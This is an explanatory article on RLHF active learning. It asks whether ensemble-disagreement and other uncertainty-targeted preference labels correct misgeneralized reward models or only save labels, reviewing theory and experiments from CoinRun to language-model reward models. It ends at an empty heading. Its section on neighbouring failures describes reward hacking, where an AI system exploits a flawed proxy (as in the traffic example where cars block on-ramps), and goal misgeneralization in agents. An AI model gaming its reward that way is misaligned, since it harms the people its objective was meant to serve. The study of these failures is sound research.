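# Do uncertainty-targeted preference labels reduce reward misgeneralization, or only save labels?

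## What are uncertainty-targeted labels, and what are they supposed to fix?

Uncertainty-targeted preference labels are human judgments that developers collect on comparisons where a model's predictions are least certain. They are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training AI systems on people's choices between outputs. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. That choice is a preference label. A reward model learns from many such labels to score outputs. The policy, the system that produces the outputs, then trains on those scores.

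Labels are slow to collect. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Some comparisons are also far more informative than others, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives as the reason to choose them carefully. Targeting would be useful even if it only saved labels. The larger hope is that it also changes which reward the model learns, so that the model makes fewer mistakes on inputs unlike its training data.

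### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives about 0.73, so people should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. A difference of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 give 0.73 again, because only the difference matters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore never determine the absolute level of a reward. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

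Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a label favoring A gives a loss of 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) and a label favoring B gives a loss of 1.31, so the surprising label changes the scores more. Labelers also make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

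A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to produce outputs with higher predicted reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy trained without the penalty tends to produce outputs whose scores are wrongly high. Some methods, such as the widely known direct preference optimization (DPO), fit the policy directly to the labels without a separate reward model. The implicit reward in DPO is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

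### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can predict 0.5 for a pair of responses for two reasons. People may be evenly split, as they might be over two equally good jokes, or the labels collected so far may contain no relevant information. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the labels themselves and remains however many are collected. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More data can remove epistemic uncertainty, so that is where the label budget should go.

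Developers usually tell them apart with an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same task with some variation between them. Christiano and colleagues gave each member its own random resample of the labels. Gleave and Irving started each member's final layer from a different random seed and, separately for each member, gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses less compute by keeping one language model frozen and training only a set of small scoring networks on top of it. The members should make similar predictions where the labels determine the answer, and the differences in training should lead them to different predictions elsewhere. The ensemble's disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

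An uncertainty score only estimates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove, and that definition leaves open which data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey that much of the field follows, cautions that the distinction between the two kinds is not absolute, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) holds that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource. Young (2026) gives a clear example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit. A million labels from the first region give no information about the bit, while a single label from the second reveals it. A high uncertainty score may therefore call for more of the same data or for different data, and a developer can't tell which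 from the score alone.

Young also trained eight-member ensembles on a noisy version of this problem. During training, the members converged on the same hedged prediction, so their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a unit of information), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. Disagreement therefore depends on how developers train the ensemble as well as on what the data leave uncertain.

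### The targeting loop

The procedure that Christiano and colleagues introduced for deep reinforcement learning has kept its outline since:

1. Train the ensemble on the labels collected so far, beginning with a small random batch.
2. Take a candidate pool of unlabeled pairs and compute every member's prediction for each pair.
3. Score the pairs with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label would be, and send the highest-scoring ones to people.
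4. Add the new labels, retrain, and return to step 2.

The natural comparison is a random baseline, which spends the same number of labels on pairs drawn at random from the same pool.

A selection rule can only pick comparisons that are in its pool, and pools differ considerably. Christiano and colleagues drew clips of one to two seconds from the policy's recent behavior, so their pool changed with the policy. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, searched a fixed archive of recorded behavior instead. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from an existing dataset and revealed the label of the top-scoring one, up to 4,096 labels.

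The simplest acquisition rule counts each ensemble member's prediction as a vote for one of two options and measures the variance of the votes. If a fraction p of the members vote for the first option, the variance is p(1−p). With ten members, a five-to-five split gives 0.25, the maximum, while a nine-to-one split gives 0.09 and a unanimous vote gives 0. This rule ignores how confident each prediction is, but information gain takes that into account. Information gain is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the ensemble's averaged prediction, minus the average entropy of the members' separate predictions. It is large when the averaged prediction is close to even but each member's prediction is nearly certain.

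Three made-up pairs show the difference. The probabilities are each member's prediction that people will prefer the first option.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Vote variance p(1−p) | Variance of the probabilities | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1.00 bit | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.71 bits |
| B | half 0.55, half 0.45 | 1.00 bit | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.007 bits |
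| C | all 0.55 | 0.99 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote rule ranks pairs A and B equally, even though a label on A is strong evidence against half the committee and a label on B is weak evidence against any member. Gleave and Irving used the variance of the predicted probabilities, which separates A from B about as well as information gain does. A rule that looks only at how close the average prediction is to 0.5 would favor pair C, even though the members agree that people would split 55 to 45 and one more label mostly adds noise. Gleave and Irving suspected that this weakened such a rule on their data, where some pairs had far noisier labels than others. The same rule makes sense when the goal is to find the winner of each contest. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) samples close contests more often because they take more votes to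 decide.

Disagreement is still the most common uncertainty-based rule for neural reward models, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), while information gain is the most common in problems with few parameters, where it is practical to compute well. Christiano and colleagues called their own rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that information gain approximates the short-run drop in uncertainty about a model's parameters, and that it can be a poor estimate of how much the model's predictions would improve in the long run. None of the scores in the table has a term for the inputs that a policy will produce after training against the reward model, so if targeting helps on those inputs, it does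 so indirectly.

### Reward misgeneralization and its neighbors

Reward misgeneralization occurs when a reward model fits its training distribution but scores inputs outside it wrongly, often because it has learned a feature that only correlated with the true reward. For example, if the better answer in the training pairs is nearly always the longer one, then "longer is better" and "more accurate is better" fit the labels about equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance. Even a large number of correct labels does not rule this out, since many rewards can fit even an infinite dataset, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from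 Human Feedback* (2023) stresses. The labels that would help are on disambiguating cases, where the intended reward and its rival rank the answers differently, such as a short accurate reply against a long wrong one.

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of the policy, and it can happen even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert partner that always knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in video-game agents, one of which ran past the coin it had been trained to get and continued to the end of the level. The reward was correct in both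 cases, so better labels for a reward model would not have helped. The distinction between policy failures and reward failures is less clear with DPO, because one network represents both the policy and the implicit reward.

Reward hacking occurs when optimization exploits an error in the reward, whatever the error's origin. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor if the optimized policy earns less true reward than a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed, and self-driving cars raise it by blocking the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely. A designer chose that proxy by hand, so there was no reward model to misgeneralize,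 and no choice of comparisons could have prevented the result. Conversely, a reward model may be badly wrong about outputs that its policy never produces, and those errors don't lead to reward hacking.

Writers often use these terms interchangeably. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking. Conflating them makes it harder to judge targeted labels. Targeting can plausibly reduce errors caused by missing comparisons, but a drop in reward hacking might instead come from a stronger drift penalty, and a persistent failure might come from the policy.

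### Two predictions and a test

The two views of targeting predict different curves for a reward model's error on out-of-distribution comparisons, plotted against the number of labels. If targeting only saves labels, targeted and random labeling reach the same error, but targeting gets there with fewer labels. If targeting reduces misgeneralization, it gives a lower error or a better policy than random labeling, either when the two reward models are equally accurate on held-out data or at label budgets where the random curve has already flattened.

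In a hypothetical example, random labeling lowers the error to 30% after 5,000 labels, and further labels barely reduce it. If targeted labeling reaches 30% after 2,000 labels and stays there, it has only saved 3,000 labels. If it goes on to reach 20%, it has lowered the error further than more random labels would. A lower error at 2,000 labels doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

The line between reducing misgeneralization and only saving labels is less sharp than this makes it sound. Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 is disambiguating and that people label such comparisons correctly 90% of the time. Applied to this case, Young's bounds imply that at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact remains after 7,800 random labels, while ten labels placed directly on disambiguating cases bring it below 2%. Random labels would eventually reduce the uncertainty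 too, so with unlimited labels, targeting would only improve efficiency. But a project limited to 5,000 labels would, in practice, be stuck with the uncertainty that random labeling leaves. If the pool contains no disambiguating cases, neither approach reduces the uncertainty. Targeting also needs a rule that finds the disambiguating pairs, and selecting pairs by disagreement may or may not find them.

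Accuracy on held-out data, the labeled comparisons that developers keep back from training, can fail to reveal a misgeneralized reward because these comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. If a model that scores by length and a model with the intended reward prefer different responses in only 1% of test comparisons, their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for policies. When the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as near-optimal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found the problem in practice with robot-arm reward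 models that passed their tests but produced failing policies when used for training.

Held-out accuracy does have a use in the test, as something to hold fixed. Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too, so a targeted model might improve out of distribution merely because it is further along the same path. *Effective robustness*, a measure from image classification, subtracts that part. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) writes it as

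ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in)

where acc_in and acc_out are a model's accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data, and β(acc_in) is the out-of-distribution accuracy that ordinary models with the same familiar-data accuracy reach. Here the ordinary models would be reward models trained on random labels at several budgets. If those with 70% held-out accuracy get 60% out of distribution, and a targeted model with 70% gets 66%, then ρ is six points. "Efficiency only" predicts a ρ of about zero. The held-out set has to be a random draw that the acquisition rule never touched, or the two models face different yardsticks. A positive ρ can also belong to a model that is still bad in absolute terms, so the raw error matters alongside it.

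The most relevant unfamiliar inputs are the outputs of a policy that has trained against the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between its prediction quality on the training distribution and on the optimized policy's distribution. Testing the policy itself is more direct, but it can miss real differences between reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark study of reward models, policies were about equally good when trained against reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5, but markedly worse when the reward model's training prompts did not match the policy's. A fair comparison of targeted and random labels therefore has to use the same starting policy, prompts and amount of optimization for both.

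## How could asking where models disagree change which reward is learned?

A label can change which reward a model learns by ruling out alternatives. After any finite set of labels, many candidate rewards usually still fit. Theorists call these candidates the *version space*, and each new label removes those that predicted the other answer. A correct label removes none if all the remaining candidates predict the same answer, but when they disagree, either answer removes some of them. So only labels from the *disagreement region*, the inputs on which at least two remaining candidates differ, can separate rewards that agree almost everywhere else, and randomly chosen inputs may seldom fall in that region.

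### Query by committee

In simple problems the saving is large. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of points on a line that are negative up to a hidden threshold and positive beyond it. Reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε labels on randomly chosen points. Binary search takes only about log₂(1/ε), because it labels the midpoint of the remaining range each time, halving the range. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about 20 labels instead of a million.

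For most models, nobody can compute such a midpoint. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed approximating it by training an even number of models on the same labels, finding an input that half of them classify one way and half the other, getting its label, and retraining. With a large committee, each label comes close to halving the version space. They analyzed two toy problems, a number-guessing game and a simple linear classifier, and in both the error fell exponentially with the number of labels. With random inputs, the error fell only as an inverse power, because more and more inputs landed where the models already agreed.

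In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved a more general theorem for a committee of two models. Their algorithm draws inputs at random, discards those the two models agree on, and requests labels for the rest. If each requested label is expected to provide at least some fixed amount of information, the algorithm reaches error ε after examining roughly 1/ε inputs and requesting labels for about log(1/ε) of them.

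Information gain isn't enough by itself, though. Freund and colleagues describe a problem with two unrelated thresholds to learn. An algorithm could keep halving the range of possible values for one threshold, gaining a full bit each time, and never locate the other. Similarly, a project could use its labels to measure precisely how much people dislike long answers and learn nothing about whether they value accuracy. Drawing inputs at random and then filtering them avoids this, because inputs that help locate the other threshold keep turning up.

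The theorem assumes that some candidate fits the true labels perfectly and that the labels have no noise. It also assumes that the committee members are drawn at random from all the candidates that fit, and that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the pool. Reward models violate all of these assumptions to some degree. People contradict each other, networks that differ only in their random seed are not a random sample of all the candidates that fit, and a policy produces outputs unlike those in the pool as it is optimized.

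Noise alone removes much of the advantage of targeting. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) explains that a single label can safely eliminate a candidate only if a perfect candidate exists. Otherwise, a candidate that does badly on the selected inputs may still be the best one overall. The paper's algorithm therefore drops a candidate only when its error is, with high confidence, higher than another's, which takes more labels. Let ν be the lowest error that any candidate can reach, and ε the allowed excess over ν. In Dasgupta's bounds, when ν is large compared with ε, random labeling needs on the order of ν/ε² labels and targeting needs on the order of ν²/ε². If even the best reward mispredicts 10% of the labels and the goal is to get within one percentage point of that error, targeting reduces the number of labels by a factor of about ten, which is useful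 but no longer exponential.

The bounds also depend on the *disagreement coefficient*, which is defined using the candidates that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs. The coefficient is the largest value, across all r, of the share of inputs on which any of these candidates disagree, divided by r. For a threshold on a line it is at most 2, because the nearby candidates lie within r on either side of the best one. It is large when many nearly correct candidates each err in a different place, because together they disagree on almost every input. Targeting then saves few labels.

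Researchers are still working out such guarantees for fairly simple models. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for decision trees. The label guarantee in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* assumes that true preferences follow a model linear in known features, with no exact ties. Neither result covers a neural reward model.

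Even where the theorems hold, they show only that targeted labeling can reach the same error on the same distribution with fewer labels than random labeling needs. Targeting can change which reward is learned only if the cases where the candidate rewards disagree matter after deployment and are too rare to turn up in random labeling within the budget.

### The coin example

In the coin game that Langosco and colleagues studied, the coin always lay at the right end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward. The same ambiguity can arise in a reward model that learns from pairs of clips.

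Suppose both rewards fit every label collected so far. In 95% of the pool the coin is at the right end, and the two rewards rank the clips identically. In the other 5% the coin is somewhere else, and one clip shows an agent collecting it while the other shows an agent running past it to the wall. These are the disambiguating cases. The chance that n random labels include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

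At 10 labels the chance is 40%, and it takes 59 labels to reach 95%. A committee that holds both rewards disagrees on exactly these pairs, so a single targeted label is enough. The gap widens quickly as the cases become rarer:

| Share of disambiguating cases in the pool | Chance that 10 random labels include one | Chance that 5,000 random labels include one | Random labels for a 95% chance | Targeted labels |
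|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | nearly 100% | 59 | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | nearly 100% | 299 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 39% | about 30,000 | 1 |

A project that collects only 10 labels, drawn at random from the 5% pool, has a 60% chance of finishing with no evidence about the coin. Which of the two rewards the model learns then depends on the network's inductive bias, which favored "move right" in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. That reward would still score about 95% on held-out pairs from the same pool, but it would fail wherever the coin is somewhere else. With a fixed number of labels, finding rare cases more efficiently can therefore determine which reward the model learns, although the difference disappears with unlimited random labels from the same pool.

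The last column shows a single label but leaves out the search for the pair to be labeled. At a share of 0.01%, developers have to score about 10,000 unlabeled pairs on average to find a disambiguating one. Seung and colleagues also noted that the time needed to find a disputed input grows as the error shrinks. Computing a score is usually much cheaper than paying a person, but the number of candidates scored per label still affects how many labels are needed. With 16 candidates per label, as in Gleave and Irving's experiments, a 95% chance of reaching a disambiguating case would take 4 labels at a share of 5% and about 1,900 at 0.01%.

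Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried something close to this example in *CoinRun*, using a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. The algorithm first learned from levels with the coin at the right end. It then used unrewarded footage from 50 levels where the coin had been moved to produce two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the coin and the other to moving right. A person could pick the correct one by choosing between two images, which is one bit of feedback. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a simple policy that always headed right.

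Part of that gain may come from the extra training on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never had. A version that maximized the average of the two rewards, without any human choice, is a better comparison. It got the coin in 65.4% of levels, so the single human choice added about six percentage points. The experiment covered one game and had no random-label baseline, but it shows that a person can select the intended reward with one judgment when both candidates are already available.

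### What has to be true for one label to work

In the example, one label can distinguish the two rewards only if the pool contains a comparison with a misplaced coin, the committee includes both rewards, and the person labels that comparison correctly.

If the coin is at the right end in every pair, no number of labels can separate the two rewards. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, give a similar case based on the trolley problem. One candidate reward minimizes deaths, and the other forbids diverting a trolley toward anyone. They agree whenever one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. They differ only when both tracks have people and the current track has more. Such situations may never come up in ordinary data, so Reddy and colleagues generate them artificially. A small pool can also lack disambiguating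 pairs by chance. If one pair in 10,000 is disambiguating, a pool of 5,000 pairs has only a 39% chance of containing any.

Now suppose the pool contains pairs that could correct the reward, but every committee member has learned "move right". For such a pair, they all confidently score the clip that ends at the wall higher, so their disagreement is zero and the acquisition rule ranks the pair at the bottom. Targeting is then worse than random labeling, which would still pick such a pair one time in 20.

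Dasgupta gives an example of this problem. An algorithm that keeps a single best threshold and requests labels only near it can miss a group of points that it confidently misclassifies. It settles at 5% error even with infinitely many labels, although another threshold would have only 2.5%. An algorithm that tracks every threshold that still fits (the version space) avoids this mistake, because some of those thresholds lie on the other side of the missed group.

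An ordinary ensemble is a small sample and may not include the intended reward. If each training run independently had a 10% chance of producing the coin reward, a five-member ensemble would include it 41% of the time. If the chance were 1%, the ensemble would include it only 5% of the time.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested how much this matters using photographs of birds. In their training images, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The test images also included mismatched combinations. Lee and colleagues trained a network with two output heads to fit the labels, and added a penalty that made the heads' predictions on unlabeled test-like images close to statistically independent. They then collected labels for the 16 images on which the heads differed most and kept the more accurate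 head. That head's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4%. An ordinary two-member ensemble with the same selection step reached 36.0%, barely above the 34.8% it had without the step, probably because both members relied on the background and neither was a good candidate to select.

In another of Lee and colleagues' tasks, which paired images of digits with images of vehicles, a single label was enough to pick the better head. But they also point out that labeling random images leads to the same final accuracy once there are enough labels to identify that head. Most of the improvement therefore came from training a committee that included both hypotheses, and choosing disputed images reduced the number of labels needed to select between them. The method also used unlabeled images from the new distribution, which the developers of a reward model may lack. Deliberate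 diversification may not always be necessary. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that selecting images by plain uncertainty picked out birds on mismatched backgrounds when the classifier was pretrained.

The remaining way to fail is a wrong label. Under strict elimination, one mistake on the misplaced-coin pair permanently removes the coin reward. The committee then agrees on "move right", so disagreement no longer triggers queries that could correct the mistake. Developers can reduce this risk by treating labels as evidence and collecting several for the same pair. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%. Five labels is still far fewer than 59.

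Labelers' mistakes may not be independent. If the clip ends before the coin comes into view, or the labelers think the aim is to finish the level, asking more people repeats the mistake. Balcan and colleagues also warn that active learning is often "noise seeking", because the most informative inputs tend to be the ones people label least reliably. This is a concern when two answers are nearly tied. It seems less serious for the coin, because a person can easily see which agent got it even when the models are unsure which feature matters.

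### One label among a thousand

Elimination assumes that one contrary label rules out a reward, but a neural network is trained to reduce its average loss. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 labels and predicts each one from "move right" with 95% confidence, and is wrong only on the one label where the coin is misplaced. The loss on that label is about 3.00, against 0.05 on each of the others. Averaged over all 1,000, the contrary label raises the loss only from 0.051 to 0.054. The network can remove this increase by memorizing that one pair and still score everything else by position.

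In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a bias of this kind in large image classifiers. Training favored solutions that memorize few examples, and a model can do this by relying on the misleading feature and memorizing only the exceptions. Giving the exceptions more weight did not fix the problem, but discarding some of the ordinary examples did. The experiments of Armstrong and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the human labels to choose between finished candidates instead of mixing them into a large training set.

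The closest evidence on how many disambiguating cases ordinary training needs comes from agents that trained on the true reward. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues saw much better generalization once 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze task, the agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese usually lay until Langosco and colleagues had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

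If 2% were also enough for a reward model, a set of 1,000 labels would need 20 disambiguating ones. Drawing 1,000 pairs at random from a pool where one in 10,000 is disambiguating would supply 0.1 on average. A targeting loop could collect all 20 if the pool contains that many and the committee keeps disagreeing about misplaced coins after fitting the first few.

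## How many labels does targeting save?

In the coin example, one targeted label replaced dozens or even thousands of random ones. Real experiments have found much smaller savings, and sometimes none. Some selection rules targeted uncertainty, while others targeted convincing mistakes or pairs in which one answer was much better than the other. A large saving from a rule that didn't target uncertainty provides little evidence about whether uncertainty is a good guide.

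Researchers measure savings either by counting how many targeted labels it takes to match the score that random labeling reaches with, say, 10,000 labels, or by comparing scores at the same number of labels. Converting a difference in scores into labels requires knowing how fast the score rises as labels are added. If random labeling gains one point each time the labels double, it needs four times as many labels to close a two-point gap. If it gains five points per doubling, it needs only about a third more labels.

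The results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, since they come from simulated robots and from language models that are small or old by current standards. But later experiments still use many of the same rules.

### Games and simulated robots

The earliest evidence from deep reinforcement learning is from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with random selection on simulated robots, with 700 labels per task, and on Atari games, with 5,500. A program labeled each pair of clips by always choosing the one that earned more true reward. The targeted runs used three reward models and drew ten candidate pairs for every label. In some tasks, targeting produced worse agents than random selection did. According to Gleave and Irving, it helped in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues plotted learning curves but did not estimate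 how many labels the rule had saved.

Targeting could have saved little money. Five thousand labels took about five hours of human work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training cost about $25 in computing. Halving the labels would have saved $18 per game.

The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start of training, agents sometimes learned bizarre behavior. In Pong, for example, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Continuing to draw pairs from the agent's current behavior fixed this, and random selection can do that as well as targeting can.

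*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for learning from preferences, with six simulated teachers. One is perfectly consistent, and the others have flaws such as making random mistakes or attending mostly to the end of a clip. *B-Pref* compares selection rules on a single task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,000 or 2,000 labels and ten runs per rule. Selecting pairs by disagreement among three reward models or by the entropy of a single model's prediction beat random selection, but choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviors as possible did not.

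Single-model entropy succeeded even though it can't distinguish missing knowledge from noisy labels. Four of the six teachers make no random errors, so there was often little label noise. The uncertainty rules also selected more pairs that the teacher labeled a tie, and still produced better walkers. Ties are informative too, since they train the reward model to give both clips the same score. Lee, Smith and colleagues say they did not explore how robust the learned rewards are in new environments, so their result concerns efficiency on the training task.

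Disagreement then became a common default. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used it in every experiment because, of the rules in *B-Pref*, it had most reliably led to the best policies.

The benefit of targeting depends on the label budget. In a running task, Shin and colleagues started with 50 random labels and then added 10 per round. Selection by ensemble disagreement reached a score of 41.6, against 34.2 for random selection. The lead was smaller when they started with 25 or 100 labels. They suggest that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, and that 100 are enough to train a good reward model without targeting. If targeting only saves labels, we would expect its lead to shrink as random labels accumulate.

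*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, reports a less favorable result. It normally selects clips at random, but its ablation tested an entropy rule that picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The rule brought a modest gain, but random selection achieved most of the possible return without the extra computation. The amount of behavior each query covered mattered significantly more than which clips it contained. Christiano and colleagues likewise found in 2017 that longer clips were more helpful per label. A developer with a fixed number of labels may therefore gain more by showing more behavior in each query than by selecting queries for uncertainty.

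Most of these comparisons used simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues report that human labels on the robot tasks were half as useful as simulated ones at worst and equally useful at best. Switching from simulated to human labels could therefore require about as many extra labels as a good selection rule saves.

### A negative result on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested targeting on real human labels and a pretrained language model. Their 417-million-parameter reward model learned from people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They could label up to 4,096 comparisons from a pool of 92,858. Two of their three selection rules appeared in the earlier examples. One selects comparisons by the variance of the ensemble's predicted probabilities, and the other, *uncertainty sampling*, selects them only by how close the prediction is to even. The third, *Thompson sampling*, picks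 one ensemble member at random and selects the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of them did significantly better than random selection over five training seeds. The result was the same at 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries, which the reward model had never trained on.

The experiment could have missed a moderate saving in labels, though it would have been much less likely to miss a tenfold one. Even after training on the full dataset, a model of this size agreed with people on only 61.8% of the test comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. A rule that halved the number of labels needed might raise accuracy by only about one point at the same number of labels, and the margin of error on the full-data figure was three points.

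The failure might have come from poor uncertainty estimates, from rules that used good estimates badly, or from comparisons that were all about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle, which stood in for the human labelers and gave exact choice probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle's predictions. This let them measure an ensemble's true error on every comparison, as the divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's, and check whether disagreement was high where the error was high.

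Ensemble disagreement was only weakly correlated with the model's errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranks the errors perfectly. Even the best result explains only about 13% of the variation, so choosing the comparison with the highest disagreement was not a reliable way to find one the model got wrong.

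Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, but it does so by keeping each member close to that starting point. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, or using methods that imitate ensembles with thousands of members. The control experiments fit this explanation, since three reward models trained from scratch were enough to produce useful disagreement there.

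### When uncertainty helped a language model

Uncertainty can still save labels when reward models share pretraining. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found large savings with a reward model that was a small network on top of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano. During training, they penalized the network for moving far from its random starting weights, which helps preserve a range of different predictions. Gemini Nano also generated 100 new answers to each prompt, and the selection rule picked two of them. Gleave and Irving could select only from existing pairs, and they had warned that this might understate the benefit.

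The experiment compared four ways of picking the two answers. Passive selection picked them at random. Boltzmann selection favored answers with high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty. Infomax applied the variance rule, using the model's plausible rewards in place of ensemble members. Double Thompson sampling drew two plausible reward functions and picked the top answer under each. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro, supplied the preference labels in place of a human. Dwaracherla and colleagues then measured how often this simulated judge preferred the learned reward model's top pick, out of many answers, to a single ordinary answer from Gemini Nano.

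Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than passive selection. It also beat Boltzmann selection, the best of the rules that didn't use uncertainty estimates, by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the estimates helped. But it also beat infomax, which used the same kind of uncertainty estimate. Dwaracherla and colleagues explain that infomax can use labels to refine the score of an answer that earlier labels have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling uses them on answers that might be the best, which suits a test that depends on finding the best answer.

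### Looking for convincing mistakes

The best-known figure for label savings comes from a selection rule that doesn't use uncertainty. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to judge each step in a solution to a math problem. Their labels mark steps as right or wrong and are not preference labels, but the problem of choosing what to label is similar.

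Lightman and colleagues first trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each. Of the solutions they selected for labeling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer, and 20% were the highest-scoring ones that remained, right or wrong. A large reward model then labeled them in place of people. By comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the results at different dataset sizes, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling randomly chosen solutions.

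If a solution scores high but its answer is wrong, the reward model has made a confident error in at least one step. As in the coin example, disagreement would miss an error that every ensemble member shares. The rule can find such an error because it checks the final answer against an answer key. Developers have no such key for most of what people want from an assistant, such as tact or a good summary.

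The saving also had limits. At the largest dataset size, 200 solutions per problem, the result fell slightly below the fitted line. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because the selection already included a fifth of the pool. They also tried retraining the selecting model as labels came in, as is usual in active learning, but this was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better.

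### ActiveUltraFeedback

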